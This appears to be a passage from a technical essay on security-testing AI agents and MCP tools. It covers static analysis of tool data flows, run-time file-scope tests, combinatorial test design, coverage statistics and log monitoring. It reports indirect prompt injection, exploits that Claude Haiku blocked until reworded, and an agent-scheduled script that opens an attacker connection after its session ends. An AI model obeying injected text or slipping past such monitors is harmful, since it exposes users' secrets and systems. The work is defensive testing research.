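where ∨ means "or". The component doesn't have the property by itself, but it does have it if the condition φ is true.

### What the language model may decide

ACaM fills in the properties in three steps. First, the code analysis locks every value determined by a component's own code. For example, get_news reads the token from the environment, so its reads_secret property is YES and the language model can't change it. The language model then fills in the remaining values one component at a time, using a list of facts about each component. Finally, the code analysis recalculates every value that follows directly from the facts, which would undo any change the model made to those values.

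ACaM needs the model because some properties depend on what the code means. A branch on user.role and a branch on user.lang look alike in a data-flow analysis, but only the branch on user.role controls privileges. In the running example, the model judges that get_news doesn't leak the token, because get_news sends it to the news service only to identify itself. The model also judges that sync_prefs would leak any secret that get_news puts into STATE.

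Santra and colleagues gave the code analysis priority over the language model because language models can invent facts, lose steps in long chains and accept a misleading description. This rule stops the model from contradicting an established fact, but the model can still get an open question wrong. If it had inferred that the preferences service needed the token, it could have set may_leak_secret to NO for sync_prefs, and ACaM never changes a settled value. An attacker might encourage that mistake by giving the receiving address a name such as AUTH_URL.

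### Updating until nothing changes

After this stage, some values for the two tools still depend on conditions:

- φ₁ is true if get_news writes a SECRET value into STATE.
- φ₂ is true if sync_prefs may leak a secret.

ACaM checks the open conditions in rounds, using the values it has settled so far, and stops when a round changes nothing. The table shows the properties before and after these rounds.

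| Tool | Property | Before updating | After updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_news | reads_secret | YES | YES |
| get_news | may_leak_secret | NO | NO |
| get_news | relay | NO ∨ COND(φ₂) | YES |
| sync_prefs | reads_secret | NO ∨ COND(φ₁) | YES |
| sync_prefs | may_leak_secret | NO ∨ COND(φ₁) | YES |
| sync_prefs | relay | NO ∨ COND(φ₁) | YES |

In the first round, φ₁ is true because get_news writes the token into STATE, so all three values for sync_prefs become YES. That makes φ₂ true, and the relay value for get_news also becomes YES. The next round changes nothing, so ACaM stops. The process always ends because an agent has a finite number of values and a settled value never reopens.

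The may_leak_secret value for get_news stays NO because that tool sends the token only to the news service. The relay property records the tool's part in the leak.

ACaM then searches the finished graph for nine kinds of dangerous path, without using a language model. One search looks for a route from a SECRET channel to an outside service, and here it finds

NEWS_API_TOKEN → get_news → STATE → sync_prefs → preferences service

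### Why UNKNOWN does not mean safe

ACaM can't fully analyze some code, such as code that assembles part of itself while running, and it marks what it can't resolve as UNKNOWN. If it couldn't determine what get_news writes into STATE, φ₁ would stay unresolved, and may_leak_secret for sync_prefs would be "NO or UNKNOWN". That evaluates to UNKNOWN, because in ACaM's three-valued logic an "or" is NO only if both sides are NO.

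A NO would mean that the analysis found no leak in code it could follow. UNKNOWN means that it couldn't decide, so a tester should read the code, run the tool in isolation and watch its traffic, or keep it away from real credentials. An attacker therefore doesn't get a NO by obscuring a tool's code. But ACaM's path searches look for components with properties such as may_leak_secret, so a tester who reads only the paths found could overlook a component whose value is UNKNOWN.

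If a tool builds a file's location from a user's request, ACaM can't determine which file the tool will open, and it labels the data INTERNAL rather than UNKNOWN. Santra and colleagues chose this default because labeling every such file SECRET would produce too many false alarms. As a result, ACaM can miss a leak when the user asks for a password file.

### Accuracy on agents with known answers

The researchers collected 43 agents from public GitHub repositories. The agents have about six tools each on average, and nine of them are multi-agent systems. To measure accuracy, the researchers took 10 of these agents, made 14 altered copies with hidden leaks, and worked out the correct core properties of all 24 by hand.

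They scored each method by its macro-F1. If P is precision (the share of a method's answers of one kind that are right) and R is recall (the share of the true cases that it finds), then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of this score over the possible answers, such as YES and NO. A method can't get a high macro-F1 by answering NO to everything, even if NO is usually right.

| Method | Macro-F1 | Recall |
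|---|---|---|
| ACaM | 0.983 | 0.991 |
| ACaM without the language model | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| Language model alone | 0.814 | 0.853 |

The comparison overstates how well a language model alone would perform in practice, because Santra and colleagues tried two models with six prompting strategies each and kept the best of the 12 results for each agent. A real user wouldn't know in advance which combination would work best.

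Adding the language model to the code analysis improved the results a lot for a few agents and very little for most. Three of the 24 agents account for about 85% of the total improvement, and two of those are versions of the same program. Among the 14 altered copies, the average rose from 0.923 to 0.993. Without the two copies that improved most, it rose only from 0.983 to 0.994.

The code analysis alone takes about five seconds per agent and needs no paid model. The full version takes 57 seconds on average and costs $0.77. A developer could reasonably run the code analysis after every change and the full version before a release.

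The full version also gave stable results. When Santra and colleagues ran it 15 times on each agent, only 0.5% to 2% of the property values changed between runs. But the accuracy score covers only the 19 core properties. They did not label the extended properties, which matter a good deal in the real agents discussed below.

### Planted leaks and missing steps

The 14 altered copies also tested whether ACaM could reconstruct a leak from start to finish. The researchers planted one or two leaks in each copy and left the tool descriptions unchanged. They then scored seven facts about each leak, including the secret, the tool that starts the leak, the ordered chain of function calls and the function that sends the data out. The score for one leak is

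(facts fully right + 0.5 × facts partly right) / 7

A method that gets six facts right and the chain of calls partly right scores 6.5/7, or 0.929. ACaM averaged 0.980. The better of the two language models averaged 0.903, again with the best prompting strategy for each agent. Two ordinary code-analysis programs, Pysa and Semgrep, scored 0.342 at most. Neither has a built-in way to represent a language model that passes data between tools. Giving Pysa a simple stand-in for the model lowered its score to 0.225.

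The methods differed most on the chain of calls. The language models failed to recover the full chain in 40% of cases, compared with 7% for ACaM. They usually identified the secret and the exit correctly but left out functions in between. Both figures are the share of chains with at least one error, not the share of steps missed. ACaM's 7% is probably a single chain, since there were only 14 test agents.

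The researchers planted the leaks, so they had a known answer to score against, but they also designed the program that had to find them. Leaks in real software may take forms they didn't think of. Only two of the 14 copies have leaks like the one in the two-tool example, where a secret passes through shared memory or a separate program. ACaM scored 1.000 on both, while the language models scored between 0.857 and 1.000. So ACaM can reconstruct such leaks, but two cases are too few to establish how much better it is than a language model.

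### What ACaM found in unmodified agents

Santra and colleagues next ran ACaM on all 43 original agents, with nothing planted. After a check for false alarms, 1,920 paths remained, counting each source-destination pair once.

| Kind of vulnerability | Paths | Typical severity |
|---|---|---|
| Running an attacker's code | 107 | Critical |
| Exposing passwords or other credentials | 16 | Critical |
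| Indirect prompt injection | 1,692 | High |
| Unsafe database queries | 64 | High |
| Missing access control | 15 | High |
| Network requests to an attacker's choice of address | 6 | High |
| Unsafe content in web pages | 4 | High |
| Other | 16 | Medium |

The researchers examined all 123 critical paths by hand and confirmed that each exists in the code, though an attacker might be unable to use some of them. They also wrote working exploits for ten findings, which therefore have stronger support. Six of the ten are critical, and all six let an attacker run code. In one, a poisoned search result led an agent to run the attacker's Python program. In a less severe case, an attacker who guessed at other customers' records got them in two of four attempts. Seven of the exploits needed only the agent's ordinary inputs, while the other three required an attacker who could already write files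 on the same computer or in shared storage.

All ten exploits worked on agents that used qwen2.5:7b, a small model with little safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked crude attempts, but all ten worked after the researchers reworded them. They did not try stronger models, which might resist some of the attacks. Two of the exploits work regardless of the model, because the agent runs code hidden in a tampered file at startup, before the model makes any decision. Six of the ten findings relied at least partly on extended properties, whose accuracy the researchers didn't measure.

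The evidence for the other 1,797 paths is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ACaM also uses by default to fill in properties, judged each path from its source code and ACaM's evidence. It accepted 99.4% of the high-severity candidates and 98.4% of the medium ones. Rates that high could mean that ACaM raises few false alarms, or that the model tends to accept the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Manually checking a random sample would help settle this. Cui was stricter in a similar study, using five models' assessments of 150 candidates only to decide which cases needed attention, never as proof.

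Indirect prompt injection makes up 94% of those 1,797 paths, or about 39 paths per agent. Any agent that reads outside content has this exposure, so the count mostly reflects how many ways outside text can reach an agent.

### Paths that the code allows but the model may never take

ACaM can't predict which tools the model will choose, so it assumes the model may call any of them in any order. Once a tool returns secret or untrusted data to the model, ACaM treats every tool the model can call as a possible recipient. In the office assistant, text from read_mail could therefore reach all eight tools. This assumption suits a tester who wants to rule out a leak, since a safe result shouldn't depend on which tools the model usually calls. It is less useful for judging how likely a leak is. ChainFuzzer, by contrast, confirmed its chains by getting an agent to follow them.

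ACaM also records functions that clean or check data, but it never lowers a label because of them, since the same check may be enough for one destination and not for another. This can produce false alarms. Cui found that operations that look dangerous often turn out to be guarded.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) had already built a graph of this general kind in *AgentFlow*. They applied it to 5,399 agent programs and found 238 risky routes from a prompt to a powerful tool. Their graph also includes everything the program permits, with separate nodes for approval rules, so a tester can see that an email tool, for example, needs a person's consent. Santra and colleagues don't compare ACaM with AgentFlow, so their results can't show whether ACaM improves on it.

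### Code that ACaM cannot read

ACaM analyses only Python. The researchers expect to extend it to other languages by replacing three parts of the program, but haven't done so yet. ACaM also excludes remote services whose code is unavailable, compiled components, software that modifies itself after deployment, and deliberately obscured code. Its threat model covers an attacker who hides an ability behind an innocent description, but not one who writes code to defeat the analysis.

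ACaM excludes remote services, which matters for agents that use MCP because publishers run many MCP servers on their own infrastructure. If find_colleague runs on such a server, ACaM can detect that the query goes to the directory service, but not that the operator forwards it to an analytics company.

The graph also describes the agent's code, not the environment where it runs. A company's firewall may block a path that ACaM reports. Conversely, an automated workflow may publish an agent's output through a step that isn't in the agent's source code, as happened in Meged's attacks on coding agents.

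### MCP-FSD and files outside a tool's scope

A tester can also look for undeclared abilities by running the tools. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, did this with a program called MCP-FSD, which looks for tools that can be steered into opening files they have no business with. They define this file-related form of capability laundering as

Reach(t) ⊄ B(t; d)

Reach(t) is the set of file operations that an attacker can cause by influencing the arguments of tool t. B(t; d) is the set of file operations that the tool's description and its deployment d justify. The tool has a problem if Reach(t) contains any operation that is not in B(t; d).

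One example is git_add, a tool in Anthropic's MCP server for the version-control system Git. It is supposed to stage a project's files, or prepare them for the next saved version. An attacker could supply a path that led out of the project folder to a private key, and the tool would stage the key. A call to git_diff_staged would then return the key's contents to the agent. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

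MCP-FSD tests each suspected flaw with a fake credential file and three runs:

- The attack without a sandbox must return the contents of the fake file.
- A normal request inside a sandbox must still work.
- The same attack inside the sandbox must fail to return the contents.

Together, the runs show that the flaw can be exploited on an unprotected machine and that a sandbox can stop it without breaking the tool. The researchers started with 21,097 listed servers and confirmed 150 cases. An ordinary file path was enough in 144 of them, and the other six needed a specially prepared document or other structured file.

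The 150 cases don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers tested only selected candidates. Of the 4,806 servers they managed to start and classify, 787 (16.4%) could handle files although their main purpose was something else. Huang and colleagues treat this only as a reason to look closer, since a server may legitimately save its own data.

MCP-FSD also has to decide which files a tool should be able to open. A language model drafts that boundary, and the researchers haven't measured how often it is right. They deliberately place the fake file outside the boundary, so the third run shows that the sandbox enforces the boundary, but not that the boundary is correct. The project folder is an obvious limit for git_add, but it is harder to know which folders the developer of a tool named read_build_log had in mind.

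Santra and colleagues describe MCP-FSD as a test of single tools, which is mostly accurate. The git_add test replays two calls, but MCP-FSD doesn't search systematically for combinations.

### Finding abilities by reading code and by running it

ACaM and MCP-FSD would miss some of each other's findings. MCP-FSD is not designed to detect the leaked news token, because the token comes from an environment variable rather than a file and goes to an outside service rather than into the tool's reply. ACaM might miss the flaw in git_add, because the attacker chooses the file while the tool is running and a separate library reads it. JavaScript would also be an obstacle for ACaM, and 54.3% of the suspicious code locations that MCP-FSD flagged were in files from the JavaScript platform Node.

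A run-time test can cover any language, but only if the program starts. In the MCP-FSD study, 86.3% of Python servers started, compared with 72.7% of Node servers and 11.9% of those written in Rust. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a scanner that requests a server's tool list if the server starts and otherwise takes the list from the source code. For servers that complete the run, the scanner also compares the network access their tools declare with the traffic it observes.

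*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared the two approaches on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The code scan flagged both Python servers and none of the seven in JavaScript, while the run-time test flagged all nine. This is weaker evidence for run-time testing than it seems. The code scan only matched keywords and didn't support JavaScript. Five of the JavaScript servers had different flaws but the same run-time risk score of 60.7, so the test may have reacted to something they had in common. The comparison included no harmless servers, so it doesn't show how often the run-time test would raise a false alarm.

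A run-time test also covers only the code paths it executes. If sync_prefs sent the token only on the last day of the month, a test on any other day would miss it, whereas an analysis of the code could find the path. But a run-time test has the advantage of including the real libraries, network rules and permissions.

A tester can use a path from ACaM to plan such a run. For the news agent, the tester would put a fake token in NEWS_API_TOKEN, have the agent call get_news and then sync_prefs, and search the outgoing traffic for the token. ACaM supplies the two tools and their order, which neither tool's description suggests. If the token appears in the request to the preferences service, the leak works in practice. If it doesn't, the tester still has to find out whether a firewall blocked the request, the agent skipped a call or ACaM was wrong about the path.

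## Estimating what a test has not reached

A tester can use a path from ACaM to plan one more run. But testing has to stop eventually, and whoever approves the office assistant will want to know how much remains untried. A tester can count the possible tool sequences, cover many of them with a few well-chosen tests, estimate from rare results how much is still unseen, and list everything the assistant's permissions would allow. Each method misses something that another can find.

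### Counting tool sequences

The office assistant has eight declared tools. Leaving out repeated calls, there are 8 ways to use one tool, 8 × 7 = 56 ways to use two in order, and 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 ways to use three:

8 + 56 + 336 = 400

Now suppose the server also offers a ninth tool, approve_payment, but only to finance directors. A tester with an ordinary account doesn't get it. With nine tools, the total is

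9 + 72 + 504 = 585

so 185 sequences, or about 32%, are missing from the test plan. The missing share grows with the length of the sequence. The ninth tool appears in one-ninth of single calls, two-ninths of pairs and three-ninths of triples. Among sequences of five different tools, it appears in more than half.

The 32% counts every sequence equally, whatever its risk. Of the 400 declared sequences, 156 use only the six tools the list describes as reading or searching. Only eight follow the pattern of the contract leak, in which the assistant looks at mail, fetches a company document and then sends mail or an invitation. A single call to approve_payment could do more damage than most of the other 584 sequences.

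A count of tool sequences also doesn't distinguish calls by their arguments, so sending a salary file to the payroll office and sending one to a stranger count as the same sequence. Hidden behaviour inside a listed tool doesn't change the total either. The find_colleague tool appears in 141 of the 400 sequences, and its traffic to the analytics company would affect all 141, but the total would still be 400.

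### Covering combinations with a few tests

Combinatorial testing relies on the observation that most failures in ordinary software need only a few conditions to coincide. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the failures, and larger numbers of factors caused progressively fewer. In one NASA database application, a single factor caused 67% of failures, and 93% needed no more than two. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six.

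A tester can therefore cover every pair or triple of conditions instead of every full combination. Take four settings for the office assistant:

- An outsider or a colleague wrote the text.
- A finance director or an ordinary employee runs the assistant.
- Human approval is off or on.
- The mail server is open or closed to outside addresses.

The four settings, with two options each, give 16 combinations, but five tests cover every pair of options. One test uses the first option for all four settings. Each of the other four uses the first option for a different setting and the second option for the rest. One pair, an outsider's text with a finance director's account, resembles the mismatch Costello exploited in ServiceNow.

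Rick Kuhn and four colleagues introduced the sequence covering array in 2012 to test the order of events. Failure reports had shown that failures usually depended on whether one event happened before another, not on whether it came immediately before. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* defines the array as a table in which every ordering of any t events appears in at least one row, with or without other events in between. Four tools have 24 possible three-tool orders, and six tests cover them all.

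| Test | First call | Second call | Third call | Fourth call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_mail | create_event | read_file | send_mail |
| 2 | read_file | read_mail | send_mail | create_event |
| 3 | read_file | create_event | send_mail | read_mail |
| 4 | send_mail | read_mail | read_file | create_event |
| 5 | send_mail | create_event | read_file | read_mail |
| 6 | create_event | read_mail | send_mail | read_file |

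Each row contains four three-tool orders and none appears twice, so the six rows cover 24 different orders. The order behind the contract leak (read_mail, read_file, send_mail) is in test 1, with create_event in the middle.

The savings grow with the number of tools. In NIST's library of arrays, 12 tests cover all 336 three-tool orders of eight tools, and 56 tests cover all 1,680 four-tool orders. Two tests are enough for pairs, because a tester can run the tools in any order and then in reverse. Those two tests cover every pair of listed tools but no pair that includes approve_payment, the unlisted ninth tool. Covering the three-tool orders of nine tools takes 14 tests, only two more than for eight, but the tester leaves out approve_payment because they don't know it exists.

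Agents also make the arrays harder to use. An engineer can connect devices in whatever order a row specifies, but with an agent, the model's output determines which tool is called next. ChainFuzzer's first prompts usually failed to get an agent through a whole chain, even though the chains typically had fewer than eight tools. A tester therefore has to check the log to see which orders the agent completed. For existing test suites, NIST similarly suggests measuring the combinations they already cover and then adding tests for the missing ones.

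Calling tools in a given order doesn't prove that data passed between them, since the assistant could read an email and then send an unrelated message. Data can also cross from one session to the next, for example through a calendar entry. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses measures that include combinations of values across several tests in a sequence, which is closer to the cross-session case.

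NIST's evidence also comes mainly from accidental failures in conventional software, whereas an attacker can deliberately arrange several unlikely conditions. Most of ChainFuzzer's candidate chains needed more than three tools, so a three-tool array would contain the full chain only by luck.

### Estimating the unseen from rare results

Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest find the common species quickly. Species found only once are better evidence than common ones of how many remain undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies ecologists' statistical methods for estimating that number to fuzzing, treating program behaviours as species.

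Suppose a tester runs the office assistant 500 times, with tasks drawn at random from a fixed pool, and 15 of the runs each show a behaviour that no other run shows. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows something new is

15 / 500 = 3%

To see why, imagine shuffling the 500 runs and looking at the last one. It shows something missing from the other 499 only if it is one of those 15. The chance of that is 15 in 500. The next run comes from the same pool, so its chance of showing something new is about the same.

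Böhme tried this on a fuzzer that was testing an image library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths through the code had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes by then, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash that the monitoring could detect.

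With only 500 runs, the estimate is rough. Böhme cites a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of runs. For 500 runs, this means the typical error is below about 4.5 percentage points. That limit is larger than the estimate itself, although the actual error may be much smaller.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many behaviours remain unseen. If f₁ behaviours appeared once and f₂ appeared twice, the number is about f₁² / 2f₂. With 15 seen once and 9 seen twice, that is 225 / 18, or about 12. Together they would account for the 3%, so each would appear in roughly one run in 400. Researchers are still studying how reliable such totals are, and *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to assess this.

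All these numbers depend on what counts as a behaviour. If the tester treats every differently worded email as a new behaviour, nearly every run will show one and the estimate will approach 100%. If the tester records only tool names, the estimate may fall to zero. For the assistant, it is reasonable to define a behaviour as a combination of tool, kind of data and destination. That definition captures the analytics leak only if the tester records network traffic.

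### When an event has never occurred

Good-Turing covers any new behaviour. Often the tester cares about one in particular, such as an email that takes a contract out of the company, and hasn't seen it at all. If its chance in each run is p, the chance of n runs without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees 500 clean runs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. That still allows up to about 60 cases in 10,000 conversations.

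The upper limit is much higher when the test is small. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a defence that checks each tool call just before it runs. A program searched for attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases and adapted to the results. It succeeded in 21 cases without the defence and in none with it. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate with the defence at 10%, and the paper's slightly different interval reaches 11.4%. Both limits apply to that search, which was allowed 50 episodes per case, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

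### Why both estimates fail against an attacker

Good-Turing and the rule of three assume that future inputs resemble past ones, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that do. Suppose one injected sentence in 10,000 from the tester's pool gets the assistant to send out a contract. The tester has a 95% chance of missing it in 500 runs. An attacker who finds that sentence can use it every time, however rare it was in the tester's pool.

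The route by which an injection reaches the model matters as much as its wording. GPT-5.4 resisted every injection that Sakib and colleagues placed in tool output but often followed the same text in a tool description. A limit calculated from the tool output tests would therefore not have held for tool descriptions.

Böhme saw a mild version of this in fuzzers that use earlier results to choose later inputs. The statistics predicted 71.7% code coverage at 15 minutes, based on the coverage after ten minutes, but the fuzzer reached 83.3%. The problem shrinks as a fuzzing run goes on and discoveries become rarer, but it need not shrink with attackers, who can bring in a new technique at any time.

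The estimates also can't cover anything that the test environment blocks. Böhme compares this to a net that misses every species smaller than its mesh. If the test network has no route to outside mail addresses, the assistant can't send a contract to one. More runs will push both estimates towards zero, but the behaviour may still appear on the first day of real use.

### What the permissions allow

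A tester can also work down from everything the assistant could do. Let P be the set of behaviours that its credentials, network routes and code interpreters permit, whatever its tools are called. If the inventory of these is complete, P contains all the actual behaviours A, so any undeclared behaviour must lie in P \ D, the part of P that the declarations leave out.

For the office assistant, the comparison might look like this. Here find_colleague runs on the company's own machine, and the logs include network traffic and records from the mail, file and payment servers.

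| Access | What it permits | What the tool list declares | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail account | Reading, sending and deleting mail; forwarding all new mail to another address | Searching, reading, sending to colleagues | Searching, reading, sending |
| File account | Opening, changing and deleting documents on company and partner drives | Finding and opening company documents | Finding and opening |
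| Payment account | Approving payments | Nothing | Nothing |
| Network | Connecting to any web server | Nothing | Connections to an analytics company |
| Python interpreter | Running any code that the assistant's account can run | Nothing | Nothing |

The payment account has no obvious purpose, so the tester asks an administrator why it exists. The administrator requests the server's tool list from a finance director's account and finds approve_payment. The first three methods could not have found this tool because they all started from the ordinary account. The analytics connection is easier to find because it is already in the network log.

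Where nothing is declared and nothing appears in the logs, the company can often remove the access instead of testing it. If the mail account can't create forwarding rules, no prompt can make the assistant create one through that account.

The inventory has to come from the assistant's machine as well as its configuration. NVIDIA's red team found access tokens in code repositories, command histories, settings files and environment variables. It also warns that command-line programs store credentials in predictable places on disk. A forgotten token widens P without appearing in any list of the agent's permissions.

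P must also include indirect effects. For example, another program may run a file that the assistant writes, or a second agent with more access may act on the assistant's output. Network documentation isn't enough to determine P, as Irregular's customers found when a supposedly closed environment turned out to be open.

The result is usually far larger than A. Like ACaM's assumption that the model may call any tool in any order, it ignores how likely each action is. It is useful because it doesn't depend on the attacker's choice of words.

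### What a harness log leaves out

The last column of that table is only as reliable as the logs behind it. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGATE* that a harness may detect a proposed call but not the effects produced by programs it starts or by remote services. They audited an OpenClaw deployment and matched all 37 runs and all 37 tool calls with the host's own records, but the log contained no event for one effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished.

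They also found 334 of the 376 expected stages of their test scenarios in the logs on one platform (89%) and 328 on another (87%). Some of the missing stages never happened because a policy blocked them, so logging failures explain at most part of the gap.

Monitoring the operating system can reveal actions that the agent's own logs miss. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSight* that a log inside the agent's software may show only that a script ran successfully, while a system monitor shows a process writing to a file but not why. Their program records both the agent's messages to and from the model and what its processes do. It links the two by checking which process started which, how soon an action followed a reply, and whether the same file names or commands appear in both. In one test, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send out the computer's list of user accounts,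 and AgentSight reconstructed the path from the web page to the outgoing connection. In separate tests, it slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%.

A delay can break those links. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a script and schedule it to run hourly. After the agent's session ended, the computer's ordinary scheduler ran the script, which opened a connection for an attacker. A harness log would show the installation but not the connection. Bao, Liu and colleagues argue that AgentSight would also miss the link, because the agent's process didn't start the scheduler and too much time had passed.

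AgentLoupe labels each file the agent writes and passes the label to any process that later opens the file. The researchers used these labels to trace the connection back to the original request. The monitoring slowed the agent by 4.5% to 8%. They report only two case studies and haven't measured how often the labels spread too far or miss a link.

Like ACaM, none of these programs can follow data onto a server that somebody else runs.

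### A test report for the office assistant

A report on the assistant should begin with the conditions of the test: the date, the model, the versions and hashes of the tools, the accounts and the network rules. The results may no longer hold if any of these change. The report should also state what the testers recorded, since a behaviour that nobody could observe doesn't count as tested.

In this hypothetical case, the testers ran 500 tasks from a fixed pool, 300 of them with an injected email. They then ran the 12 planned sequences for eight tools. They recorded tool calls, network traffic and changes on the company's servers for ten minutes after each run.

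| Status | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Injected emails did not get the assistant to send out a company document | 0 of 300 runs, so below about 1% for emails from this pool |
| Tested | 318 of the 336 three-tool orders had no unexpected effect apart from the findings below | Logs of the 12 planned sequences |
| Declared but untested | 18 three-tool orders | The assistant never completed them |
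| Declared but untested | Attacks that wait in a calendar entry for a later session | No test covered more than one session |
| Undeclared but found | find_colleague sends every query to an analytics company | Network traffic in all 140 runs that used the tool |
| Undeclared but found | send_mail delivers to outside addresses | A message reached the tester's own outside mailbox |
| Undeclared but found | Finance directors also get approve_payment | Tool list from a director's account; nobody has tested the tool |
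| Unknown | Whether anything can trigger mail forwarding or file deletion | The accounts permit both, but no known tool does either |
| Unknown | What the assistant could do with the Python interpreter | No run started it, but nothing blocks it |
| Unknown | Effects that begin more than ten minutes after a run | Monitoring had stopped |

The testers should report the Good-Turing estimate beside the table, along with its conditions. The estimate is that about 3% of further runs from the same pool would show a new behaviour. This isn't the chance of an attack, and the testers shouldn't combine it with the 1% limit into an overall score. The two figures measure different things, and neither covers approve_payment.

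Each status calls for different work. Testers need better prompts to reach the 18 missing orders. The company can block the analytics connection and close the mail server to outside addresses, and the testers can then check that both restrictions work. For mail forwarding, file deletion and Python, removing the access probably takes less work than testing every way to misuse it. If finance directors need approve_payment, the testers need a director's test account, a payment system with no real money and the 14-test array for nine tools.
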